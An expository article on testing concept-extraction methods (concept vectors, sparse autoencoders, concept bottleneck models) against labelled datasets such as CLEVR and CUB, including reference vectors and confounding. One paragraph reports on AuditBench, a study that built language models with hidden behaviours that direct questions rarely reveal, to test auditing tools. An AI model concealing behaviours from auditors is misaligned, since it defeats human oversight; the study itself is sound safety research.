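# Testing extracted concepts against labelled data such as CLEVR and CUB

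## Concepts inside a model and what it means to extract them faithfully

A neural network that classifies images turns each picture into a long list of numbers, then applies further layers of arithmetic to produce an output such as the name of a bird species. The numbers have no tags like "red" or "striped wing". Concept extraction, a part of interpretability research (the study of how trained networks work inside), tries to translate them into terms people understand. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines a concept as an abstract entity that people can understand, that many data samples share and that bears directly on the prediction task.

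That last condition is the hard one to check. If an extraction method returns a direction in the network's internal space, and the images that score highest on it all show red things, the network may use red as a concept. One way to test this is to run the method on images whose attributes are already known and see whether the discovered concepts match them. The attributes are known in the dataset CLEVR because a program rendered the images, and in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, because people annotated them.

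### Embeddings, concept vectors and concept scores

Take a small collection of images, each showing one object that is either red or blue and either a cube or a sphere. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, work with an example of this kind. When the model processes an image, a researcher can stop at a chosen layer and read off the numbers there. This list is the image's embedding, and it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. An extractor takes the embeddings of many images and returns concept vectors, one direction in that space for each concept it proposes. A concept score then measures how strongly a concept is present in one image. Stein and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the embedding z and the concept vector v:

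s(z, v) = (z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose the red cube is at (1, 1), the red sphere at (1, −1), the blue cube at (−1, 1) and the blue sphere at (−1, −1). The horizontal axis then represents colour and the vertical axis shape. The natural concept vector for red is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both red images and −0.71 with both blue ones. The vector for sphere is (0, −1), and adding it to the vector for red gives (1, −1), the position of the red sphere. Stein and colleagues call concept vectors that add up in this way compositional.

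A concept vector can agree with the labels on every image and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose an extractor returns (1, 0) for red but (−1, −0.9) for blue. This blue vector still sorts the four images correctly, because both blue objects get positive scores and both red ones get negative scores. But 1.9 times the red vector plus the blue vector gives (0.9, −0.9), which points at the red sphere, an object with no blue in it. Stein and colleagues found the same problem in embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. On CLEVR, the concepts from one standard extractor scored an average of 0.907 at separating images with an attribute from images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they still did not combine properly.

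### How the main extractors work

Concept activation vectors start from examples that a person has picked, so the method can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. To get a vector for red, the user gathers images of red objects and a comparison set, trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of the two groups, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, estimated a concept's importance with a directional derivative, which measures how fast the model's score for a class changes as the embedding moves slightly along the vector.

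Clustering and principal component analysis (PCA) need no concept labels. The best-known clustering method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments, computes an embedding for each segment and treats each group of similar embeddings as a concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) points out that a segment can belong to only one group. Clustering whole objects in the running example could therefore easily yield "red cube" as a single concept and never separate colour from shape. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. In the toy space above, the four points spread equally in all directions, so PCA has no basis for choosing the colour axis over a diagonal that mixes colour with shape.

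Matrix factorisation treats each embedding as a sum of parts. Fel and colleagues take random crops of images, stack the crops' embeddings as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because no entry is negative, concepts can add to one another but not cancel. Ideally, a red sphere is represented as an amount of "red" plus an amount of "sphere".

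A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a large dictionary of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x is the embedding, z holds the activations of the dictionary units, σ keeps most of them at zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. Training reduces the gap between x and x̂ while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps z sparse. Each unit, or latent, is a candidate concept. Its activation is the concept score, and its row of W_dec is the concept vector. SAEs are known to sometimes split one concept across several latents, or merge two concepts that usually appear together into a single latent.

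*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) treats three unsupervised methods, ACE, CRAFT and SAEs, as one problem under different constraints. Each method approximates the embedding matrix A by a product ZD, where Z contains concept scores and D contains concept vectors. ACE lets each row of Z select a single concept, CRAFT forbids negative entries, and an SAE limits the number of nonzero entries. Each constraint is in effect an assumption about how concepts combine inside the model, and an extractor will still return a tidy set of vectors if its assumption is wrong.

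Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) build the concepts into the classifier. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a CBM as an encoder that turns the image into an embedding, a function that turns the embedding into scores for named concepts, and a predictor, often linear, that computes the output from those scores alone. A user who sees a high score for "blue" on a red cube can correct it and watch the prediction change. A post-hoc CBM applies the idea to an already trained network. It takes concept vectors from an existing bank, scores each embedding against them, and fits only the final classifier. In the basic version of either design, the output depends on the concept scores by construction, but the scores can also carry class information that the concept names do not express, a fault known as leakage.

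### Match, encoding and use

A researcher who reports that an extractor "found red" may have any of three claims in mind, and papers often run them together.

The weakest claim is that, across the dataset, the concept's scores are high where the label is red and low where it is blue. This agreement between extracted concepts and labelled attributes is called label alignment, and checking it requires only the scores and the labels. A stronger claim is that the model encodes colour, meaning that its embeddings represent colour itself and the concept tracks colour rather than something that happens to accompany it. The strongest claim is that the model uses colour, so that changing the colour information in the embedding would change the output. Faithfulness is the agreement between extracted concepts and what the model represents and computes, so it covers both encoding and use, and label alignment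 is at most evidence about it.

An extracted concept can match a label even if the model does not encode the labelled property. If every red object in the collection happens to be a cube, a concept that follows cubes will fit the label "red" perfectly. Klotz and colleagues note more generally that an SAE latent may correlate with an attribute because of confounding, co-occurrence or background cues. A model can also encode a property without using it, but it cannot use a property that its embeddings do not carry. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for use.

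A concept can be readable from a model's embeddings even when it is irrelevant to the model's task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) rendered objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard image networks to classify one of these attributes while the other two varied independently of it. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the frozen embeddings. The probes could still predict the irrelevant attributes above chance, including colour in a shape classifier, although training had partly suppressed them. In one network, AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer could predict colour perfectly before the network had been trained. An extractor applied to the shape classifier could therefore return a direction for red that fits the colour labels, even though colour did not help predict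 the shape labels used in training.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran a stricter version with text. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the sentence embeddings with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. This was within two points of the accuracy for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, because probe accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent in a companion experiment that used random starting vectors.

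Both experiments show that the property wasn't useful during training, but they don't quite show that the output is independent of it. Testing that requires removing the property. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) comes closer, with a method for tracing which parts of a language model feed a concept probe and which feed the model's answer. Disabling the parts that fed only the probe collapsed the probe's score and, in most settings, left the generated text almost unchanged. Disabling the parts that fed only the answer changed the text every time and barely affected the probe's score.

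The literature has no single definition of "faithful", so interpreting a reported faithfulness score requires checking how the paper defines it. *FACE* (2025) defines faithfulness only by whether the model relies on an explanation's concepts to predict, and tests this by measuring how steeply accuracy falls as concepts are deleted and how fast it recovers as they are restored. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which studies the explanations language models give of their own answers, separately scores whether a concept can be decoded from the model's internal states and whether it influences the prediction. Klotz and colleagues define "interpretability" as alignment with concepts that people understand, which is close to label alignment.

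Even defining faithfulness in terms of use leaves choices open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency favours an explanation if the parts of the input it highlights are enough to preserve the prediction, while comprehensiveness favours it if the model can no longer make the prediction without them. The result concerns explanations that highlight input features, so it applies to concept vectors only by analogy. For example, where all red objects are cubes, a model may draw on both colour and shape. Colour alone would then be enough for the right answer, but deleting colour would change nothing because shape would remain.

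### Why evaluators turn to known attributes

We can't grade an extractor directly by comparing its output with the concepts the model really has, because nobody has a list of those concepts for an ordinary trained network. Extractors are meant to produce that list. This matters for SAEs because, as Rocchi and colleagues describe, many different dictionaries rebuild the same embeddings about equally well, and small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting values lead to very different sets of concepts.

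Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. Three of the designs accounted for around 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

Labelled attributes substitute for a list of the model's own concepts, which we don't have. They are independent of the extractor and easy to reuse, and they record distinctions that people draw. But they describe what people see in the images, which may differ from what the model represents. If no extracted concept matches "sphere", the extractor may have missed it or the model may never have encoded it, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. A concept that matches no label may be noise or a real feature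 that no annotator recorded. Rocchi and colleagues therefore treat recovery of human concepts as a partial sanity check and a sign of plausibility, not as ground truth.

The reliability of such readings matters to people who audit AI systems. OpenAI stressed the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond examining the reasoning a model writes out in its *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours that direct questions rarely bring out, and tried tools that read activations for information the models may not express. In their tests, SAEs gave little benefit, and tools that worked purely through prompts did best.

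### The steps of a ground-truth test

Published tests differ in detail, and some leave steps out, but the full sequence runs as follows.

1. Data. Choose or render images with recorded attributes, in the running example a colour and a shape for each. Pass them through the model and store the embeddings from one layer.

2. Reference. Decide what counts as the right answer for each attribute. Stein and colleagues average the embeddings of all red images and let this mean stand in for the model's true representation of red. Klotz and colleagues work with the column of labels directly and need no reference vector.

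3. Matching. An unsupervised extractor returns concepts without names, so pair each attribute with the concept, or group of concepts, that fits it best. In the simplest scheme of Klotz and colleagues, each latent counts as on or off for every image, and "red" goes to the latent with the highest F1, a measure that combines how many of the latent's images are red with how many of the red images it catches.

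4. Score. Combine the fits for the separate attributes into one number for the extractor, usually an average.

5. Controls. Repeat the matching and scoring with something that has learned nothing. A large dictionary offers many candidates, and some will fit "red" by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE obtains. The colour that Hermann and Lampinen read from an untrained AlexNet is a reason to test an untrained model as well as an untrained extractor.

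6. Intervention. Change one thing and watch what follows. Klotz and colleagues use pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute and check whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should, which bears on encoding. To test use, the change has to reach the model's output: Fel and colleagues shrink each concept's share of the embedding by a random factor between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the concept, feed the altered embedding through the remaining layers, and measure how far the prediction moves.

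## Datasets with known attributes

Much of a ground-truth test depends on the choice of dataset. Ideally, the dataset's list of attributes is complete and the attributes vary independently. CLEVR meets both conditions almost perfectly. CUB meets them only partly, but it consists of real photographs.

### CLEVR

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built CLEVR to test systems that answer questions about pictures, such as how many red cubes a scene contains. They generated the pictures with a program so that they would know exactly what each one showed and could trace a wrong answer to its cause. The dataset has 100,000 images, with 70,000 for training and 15,000 each for validation and testing.

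The program first draws a random scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene, their attributes and their positions relative to one another. Each scene has between three and ten objects. Each object gets a random position on the ground, shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours, so there are 96 possible combinations of shape, size, material and colour. The program places the objects so that none intersect, all are at least partly visible, and the centres of any two stay a small distance apart in the image. It then shifts the lights and camera slightly at random, and the graphics software Blender renders the image. The labels come from the scene graph, so nobody has to label the image by hand.

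The program draws each attribute at random, so colour and shape are related only by chance. Johnson and colleagues also made a version in which colour depended on shape. All cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres came in all eight colours. They trained question-answering systems on this version and then tested them on images with the cube and cylinder colours swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the accuracy of their strongest system fell from 85 to 51 per cent, while its accuracy on spheres hardly changed. The system had apparently learned to judge colour partly from shape.

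Full CLEVR scenes are awkward for testing extractors. If the model computes one embedding for the whole image, a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere has no single colour or shape to match with that embedding. Stein and colleagues avoid this by using 1,001 images that each show a single red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. Every scene in the original release has at least three objects, so these images can't simply be a subset of the original 100,000.

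The three shapes and three colours give six basic concepts and nine combinations such as "red sphere", so Stein and colleagues can test every combination for compositionality. The balance of the set also matters, since the "red" vector found by their own extractor moved away from the reference as they removed more of the red images. A single plain object is a far easier case than a photograph, and Johnson and colleagues themselves warned that a system tailored to CLEVR might fail on real-world images.

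### CUB-200-2011

Wah and colleagues released Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, in 2011. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) give the usual split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, many of which are values of the same property. For example, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that "wing colour" becomes separate attributes for red wings, brown wings and so on.

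Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a single worker on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk annotated each CUB image. The worker marked every attribute as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1, for an attribute that was not observable, to 4, for one that was definitely there. CUB also gives the positions of 15 body parts as keypoints, which are single marked points in the image, and flags whether each part is visible. Researchers can use the keypoints to check whether a concept named after the wing responds to the wing or to some other part of the bird.

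Labelling every photograph in CUB for 312 attributes takes almost 3.7 million judgements, which helps to explain why researchers keep returning to the few datasets that have such labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them.

Most of that work uses a processed version from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The workers were not bird experts, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. One worker might call a belly red, and another might call the belly of the same species rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this in two steps:

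1. Majority vote. If more than half of the images of a species have a given attribute, every image of that species gets it. Otherwise none does.
2. Filtering. An attribute stays only if at least 10 species have it after the vote. This cuts the list from 312 attributes to 112.

If workers marked black wings in 35 of a species' 60 photographs, the vote would label all 60 as showing black wings, including any in which the wings are out of view. If they marked only 25, all 60 would be labelled as lacking black wings, even if those 25 marks were correct, for example because the photographs showed males. The filter also has a practical purpose, since Koh and colleagues found, as Shin and colleagues report, that rare attributes leave too few positive examples for a model to learn from. But it also removes any marking that only a handful of species share, however easy it is to see.

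The result is a set of class-level labels, which describe the species more than the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the workers' original image-level labels on only about 82 per cent of image–attribute pairs. They also point out that a model can get every class-level label right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without examining the wings or belly. Similarly, an extracted concept that responds to exactly the species the vote labelled as black-winged will match "black wings" perfectly, whether or not the model represents wing colour. Readers of a CUB result therefore need to know which version of the labels it used.

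To test how concepts combine, Stein and colleagues selected a subset of CUB with labels organised like those of their CLEVR images. They kept 261 photographs, about 2 per cent of the collection, of birds labelled brown, white or black and small, medium or large. These labels are much less reliable than the CLEVR ones, particularly for size, because a close-up doesn't show how large a bird is unless something in the frame gives the scale. A model that appears to represent size may instead be recognising the kind of bird.

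The photographs also contain much that the 312 attributes do not cover. Stein and colleagues ran their extractor on the full set and found a concept whose top-scoring images all showed a bird in someone's hand, an attribute CUB does not label.

### Other shapes, photographs and text

Two older image sets come from research on disentanglement, which asks whether a model represents each factor of an image separately. dSprites has 737,280 small black-and-white pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. 3D Shapes has 480,000 pictures of a single object in a room, which vary in the object's shape and size, the viewing angle, and the colours of the object, floor and wall. Each combination appears exactly once in both sets, so no attribute carries information about another. The list of attributes is also complete.

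Elements is a more recent synthetic set with known concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use it alongside CUB and another set of real photographs to compare a model's concept scores directly with the true labels. They argue that the final classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that the underlying concepts mean what their names suggest.

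COCO (Common Objects in Context) contains photographs of everyday scenes in which people have outlined objects from 80 categories. The labels cover which objects are present, but not their colour or texture. Anything outside the 80 categories is unlabelled. Knives and forks tend to appear together on dining tables, so an extractor may have little basis for separating them.

The Truth set extends the same kind of test to language models. Stein and colleagues took 1,125 statements from its 4,127 texts. Each statement is about animals, companies or inventions and is labelled true or false. They computed the embeddings with Llama 2, an openly available language model. A statement's topic is usually clear from its words, but a model that has never learned the relevant fact cannot encode whether the statement is true, even if the label is accurate.

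Researchers have also made synthetic image sets such as SUB, synCUB and synCOCO for tests that change an attribute. Some benchmarks use synthetic embeddings instead of images and text.

### Generators with adjustable concepts and labels

A researcher who gets a poor result on a fixed dataset often can't tell whether the method or the labels are at fault. To address this, Skirzyński and colleagues wrote two programs that generate datasets to the user's specifications. They designed the programs for concept bottleneck models rather than unsupervised extractors, but testing an extractor requires the same control over the data.

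The first program draws cartoon robots of two made-up types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body features define a robot, among them head shape, antennae and knees. Seven of these have two values each, while feet come in ten forms (five pointy, five flat) and hands in six, which gives 7,680 different robots. Each can appear in any of 71 colour schemes, and colour has no bearing on the type. The researcher also chooses the rule that turns features into a type. In the main experiments, each robot gets a score

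s = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2s)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other listed features scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Give it knees and the score drops to −1.5, which makes it almost certainly a Drent. So the true importance of every feature is known, which is never the case for CUB.

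Several other settings are open to the researcher:

- Concepts. "Foot shape" can be one attribute (pointy or flat) or ten separate ones, and the researcher can make a feature rare or keep one of its forms out of training.
- Annotation quality. Labels can go missing at random or in a biased way. In the biased setting, a label disappears with probability 1.5p if the feature is present and 0.5p if it is absent, so at p = 0.2 the set loses 30 per cent of its "yes" labels and 10 per cent of its "no" labels.
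- Data type. The same robot can be an image, a written description or a row in a table. Lower image resolution makes small features hard to see, and a description can mention a feature vaguely or leave it out.

The second program makes Sudoku boards. A standard board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 concepts that must all hold. The program generates valid boards, corrupts some of them, and renders them all with a mixture of printed and handwritten digits. The researcher controls the resolution, the handwriting and the share of wrong training labels.

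In the robot experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the list of concepts. The training images contained only six of the ten foot forms, while the test images contained all ten. A neural network with no concept layer reached 88 per cent accuracy. A CBM trained on all the concepts in the true rule except elbows started at 84.5 per cent and rose to 92.0 per cent when the researchers corrected all its concept predictions. Another CBM, trained with the six foot forms an annotator would have seen in training instead of "pointy or flat", reached only 85.7 per cent after full correction. Forty per cent of the test robots had a foot form absent from the training images. The correct label for all six foot concepts was "no" for these robots, so the classifier could not tell whether their feet were pointy or flat.

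One variant of the CBM, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, still encoded the missing information, but not in a form that carried over from the familiar feet to the unseen ones. A probe trained on robots with the unseen feet could tell pointy from flat with 99 per cent accuracy, while probes trained on the familiar feet scored between 30 and 90 per cent on the same robots. This is a problem for any test that derives its right answer from labelled examples, because a vector for "pointy" based on some kinds of pointy feet may miss how the model represents other kinds.

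The concept detectors recognised knees no better than chance in images of 32 by 32 pixels, even though the program had drawn the knees, their labels were exact and the type depended on them. An extractor that found no concept for knees in such a network would probably be right, but it would get a lower score.

Annotation quality also mattered. When the researchers let CLIP label the concepts and then replaced a CBM's concept predictions with the true values, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. It fell by a similar amount when they only rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. The classifier had evidently been relying on information leaked through small differences in the scores.

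Skirzyński and colleagues also compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the feature that most often needed correcting. Overall accuracy for a set of labels can therefore hide a serious fault in one attribute.

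Small error rates for individual concepts left many Sudoku boards with at least one error. If each of 27 concepts is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 24 per cent of boards have at least one error. If each is wrong 3 per cent of the time, about 56 per cent do. The measured results were similar, with each detector only a few percentage points less accurate at low resolution, but the share of boards with an error rising from a quarter to more than half.

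Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to hold for real tasks that share the same mechanism, but they caution that absolute accuracy will probably be lower there. That seems right, since the generators are most useful for showing why a method fails, and measuring how often it fails still requires photographs.

The table sets the main datasets side by side. "Exact" means that a label is true of the image or text by construction.

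| Dataset | Source | Labels | Relation between attributes | Attribute list | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, full scenes | Rendered | Exact | Independent | Complete for objects; lights and camera also vary | Object positions |
| CLEVR, single objects | Rendered | Exact | Three shapes crossed with three colours | Shape and colour only | Not part of the test |
| CUB, image-level | Photographed | Judged by one worker per image | Correlated through species | Partial (312) | 15 body parts |
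| CUB, class-level | Photographed | Judged, then decided by vote | Correlated; identical within a species | Partial (112) | 15 body parts |
| CUB, colour and size | Photographed | Judged | Correlated through species | Partial (6) | 15 body parts |
| dSprites and 3D Shapes | Rendered | Exact | Independent | Complete | Object position in dSprites only |
| COCO | Photographed | Judged | Correlated through typical scenes | Partial (80 object types) | Object outlines |
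| Truth, subset | Text | True or false, plus topic | Topic crossed with truth | Partial | None |
| Robots | Rendered, written or tabular | Exact, or degraded on purpose | Set by the researcher | Complete, or cut on purpose | None listed |
| Sudoku | Rendered | Exact | Correlated; one change can break several rules | Complete for validity | Fixed by the grid |

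## Turning labels into reference vectors inside the model

A label such as "red" describes an image, while an extractor returns a direction in embedding space. A direction can match the labels and still be wrong, as the blue vector in the four-object example showed. To check the direction itself, we need a reference vector for red, computed from the embeddings and the labels. There are several ways to compute one, and they don't always give the same result.

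### Means, differences and probes

In the four-object example, let c be a vector for colour and s a vector for shape, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A red sphere then has the embedding c + s, a red cube c − s, a blue sphere −c + s and a blue cube −c − s.

Evaluators usually centre the embeddings first by subtracting the dataset's average embedding, μ, from each one. A model's embeddings often share a large component unrelated to any one attribute, which can dominate the cosine similarity. If every embedding in the example also shared a component of length 5 at right angles to both c and s, the average red and average blue embeddings would have a cosine of 0.92, although the two colours are opposites. Red and sphere would have a cosine of 0.96, although they are unrelated. Centring removes the shared component, and the cosines become −1 and 0.

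Let μ₊ be the average embedding of the images with the attribute and μ₋ the average of those without it. The three usual reference vectors are:

- Mean embedding: r = μ₊ − μ
- Difference of means: r = μ₊ − μ₋
- Probe weights: r = w / ‖w‖, where w and b minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))), with yᵢ = 1 if image i has the attribute and −1 if not

Stein and colleagues use the mean embedding. Rocchi and colleagues list the other two among the ways to build a post-hoc CBM's concept bank. The probe version is the concept activation vector described earlier, so the same calculation can be the extraction method in one paper and the reference for testing extracted concepts in another.

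After centring, the mean and the difference of means point in the same direction. If a share p of the images has the attribute, then μ = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and therefore

μ₊ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the choice between them doesn't affect the score unless the images "without" the attribute come from somewhere else, for example if the evaluator compares red objects with random photographs.

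Probe weights can point in a different direction from c, because the probe is trained to separate two groups, not to describe how they differ. Suppose brighter light moves an embedding equally along c and a third direction e, at right angles to c and s. A probe can cancel out the effect of the light by subtracting the component along e from the component along c. Its weight vector is then proportional to c − e, which separates the colours perfectly but has a cosine of only 0.71 with c. The difference of means still gives c, provided that the lighting doesn't vary with colour.

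### Fifteen references from CLIP

Stein and colleagues computed mean CLIP embeddings for their single-object CLEVR images. This gave 15 reference vectors: three for colours, three for shapes and nine for pairs such as "red sphere". After centring, the colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to the shape vectors, with cosines near 0, but vectors within each group were not orthogonal to one another. The bird photographs and the true-or-false statements gave a similar pattern. Stein and colleagues concluded that compositional concepts should have this structure and designed their extractor to produce it.

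Part of the pattern comes from arithmetic. Stein and colleagues show that when every combination of colour and shape is equally common, the centred vectors for red, green and blue must add up to zero. Three nonzero vectors that add up to zero can't all be at right angles to each other. If they have equal lengths, they point 120 degrees apart and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. This is true of any model, even one that has learned nothing about colour.

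The right angles between colours and shapes are also consistent with CLIP representing colour and shape separately, but they don't show that it does. Stein and colleagues prove that these angles are to be expected in a space with many dimensions, but their proof assumes that the vector for each colour–shape pair is an independent random draw. Under that assumption, the vectors for the red sphere and the red cube have nothing in common that could represent red. Averaging over the random vectors still produces "colour" and "shape" references that are nearly orthogonal.

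The nine pair references allow a stricter check of whether the model simply adds colour and shape. If it does, the centred vectors for red and sphere should sum to the centred vector for red sphere, so the cosine between the sum and the pair vector should be 1. For nine independent random vectors, the cosine would be about 0.71, because the separate effects of colour and shape together would account for only half of the variation among them.

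Stein and colleagues also tested the references by training a linear model to recognise each pair of concepts from an image's scores on the single concepts. For example, the model had to identify red spheres from the scores for "red" and "sphere". Average precision, which is 1 when every correct image ranks above every incorrect one, was almost perfect on CLEVR, 0.81 on the bird subset and 0.63 on the statements. The CLEVR result shows that the references are good enough to identify combinations, but nine tight clusters in random positions could pass the same test.

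The lower figures for birds and statements show that the reference itself can be poor. On the bird subset, the references for brown, white and black each scored at least 0.98 at separating images with the attribute from images without it, while the reference for "large" scored 0.85. If an extractor's result differs from the reference for "large", the extractor hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### When red things are mostly spheres

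In a balanced dataset, the red objects are half spheres and half cubes. Their shapes cancel out in the average, and the mean embedding for red is exactly c. If 90 per cent of red objects are spheres and 10 per cent are cubes, the average becomes

0.9(c + s) + 0.1(c − s) = c + 0.8s

Its cosine with c is 1 / √(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. An extractor that perfectly recovers the model's representation of colour now scores 0.78 instead of 1, even though that representation hasn't changed.

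This calculation leaves out centring, which changes nothing if there are as many blue objects as red ones and 90 per cent of the blue ones are cubes. In that case the reference for sphere is s + 0.8c, and its cosine with the reference for red is 0.98, so two properties that the model represents entirely separately have almost the same reference. An extractor that blends them into a single concept, c + s, scores 0.99 against the reference for red, higher than the extractor that got colour right. If the blue objects are instead evenly split between shapes, centring halves the contamination, and the reference for red becomes c + 0.4s, which has a cosine of 0.93 with c.

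One remedy is to average the combinations instead of the images. The evaluator computes one mean for red spheres and another for red cubes, then gives the two equal weight:

½(c + s) + ½(c − s) = c

Stein and colleagues assume in their proof that the data contain roughly equal numbers of each combination, in which case the two averages coincide. The remedy requires at least some images of every combination. CLEVR can provide these, but in CUB a bird's colour and size both depend on its species, so some combinations may be rare or missing.

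A probe can also reduce the contamination. The effect is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, an older method that has a closed formula for its weights:

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

S is the within-group covariance matrix, which measures how much the embeddings vary among red objects and among blue ones. Shape still varies within each group, so multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the shape component of the difference relative to the colour component. In the mirrored example, where 90 per cent of red objects are spheres and 90 per cent of blue objects are cubes, adding random variation with a variance of 0.25 in every direction gives a weight vector whose cosine with c is 0.95. With a variance of 1, the cosine is 0.86. Both are closer to c than the difference between the group means, which has a cosine of 0.78.

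None of these methods can separate colour from shape if every red object is a sphere and every blue object is a cube. The colour and shape labels are then identical, so all three formulas give c + s, which has a cosine of 0.71 with c.

### The choice of images

A reference also depends on which labelled images the evaluator uses, even when the model and the attribute stay the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) for ResNet18, a standard image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They took 19,733 labelled photographs from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal, and split each set into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. For each of 32 concepts, they then computed one concept activation vector from ADE20k and another from Pascal.

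Both sets of vectors detected their concepts, averaging 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". An extractor that matched the ADE20k vector for "rock" exactly would therefore have a cosine of about zero with the Pascal vector.

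Two good vectors for one concept can differ this much because a model may carry the same information in several places. If red objects differ from blue ones along two orthogonal directions, a probe can use either direction and classify every image correctly. Which direction it learns depends on what else varies in the training images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two collections explain their result. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. Some of the gap may also come from the fitting, since a probe in hundreds of dimensions often has many solutions that work about equally well. Fitting the vectors on two halves of the same collection would give a baseline for this effect.

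The choice of images had a similar effect on a method that names single neurons after the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k images and "horse" with Pascal images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's own training data, but admit this is hard because few large collections have concept labels. The advice is also hard to apply to tests on CLEVR. A reference vector for "red" taken from plain rendered objects may fit those objects but not the way the same model represents a red bird.

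The formulas also return a vector when the model doesn't encode the attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear probes to the embeddings of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, adjusted as if each CUB attribute and each species occurred in one image out of 200. The median was 65.9 per cent for the species and only 2.3 per cent for the attributes. The adjustment lowers the figures for common attributes, but the gap is still very large. For many CUB attributes, a probe on such a network would supply a reference vector that barely detects the attribute. Reporting each probe's accuracy on unseen images alongside its reference vector would at least show which references deserve any trust.

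### Attributes the model never uses

Probes can read colour from a shape classifier, and all three formulas would turn that information into a reference vector. Suppose the layers after the embedding z compute the score for "sphere" as z · s. Moving the embedding along c leaves this score unchanged, because c and s are at right angles. An extractor that returns c will still match the reference for red perfectly.

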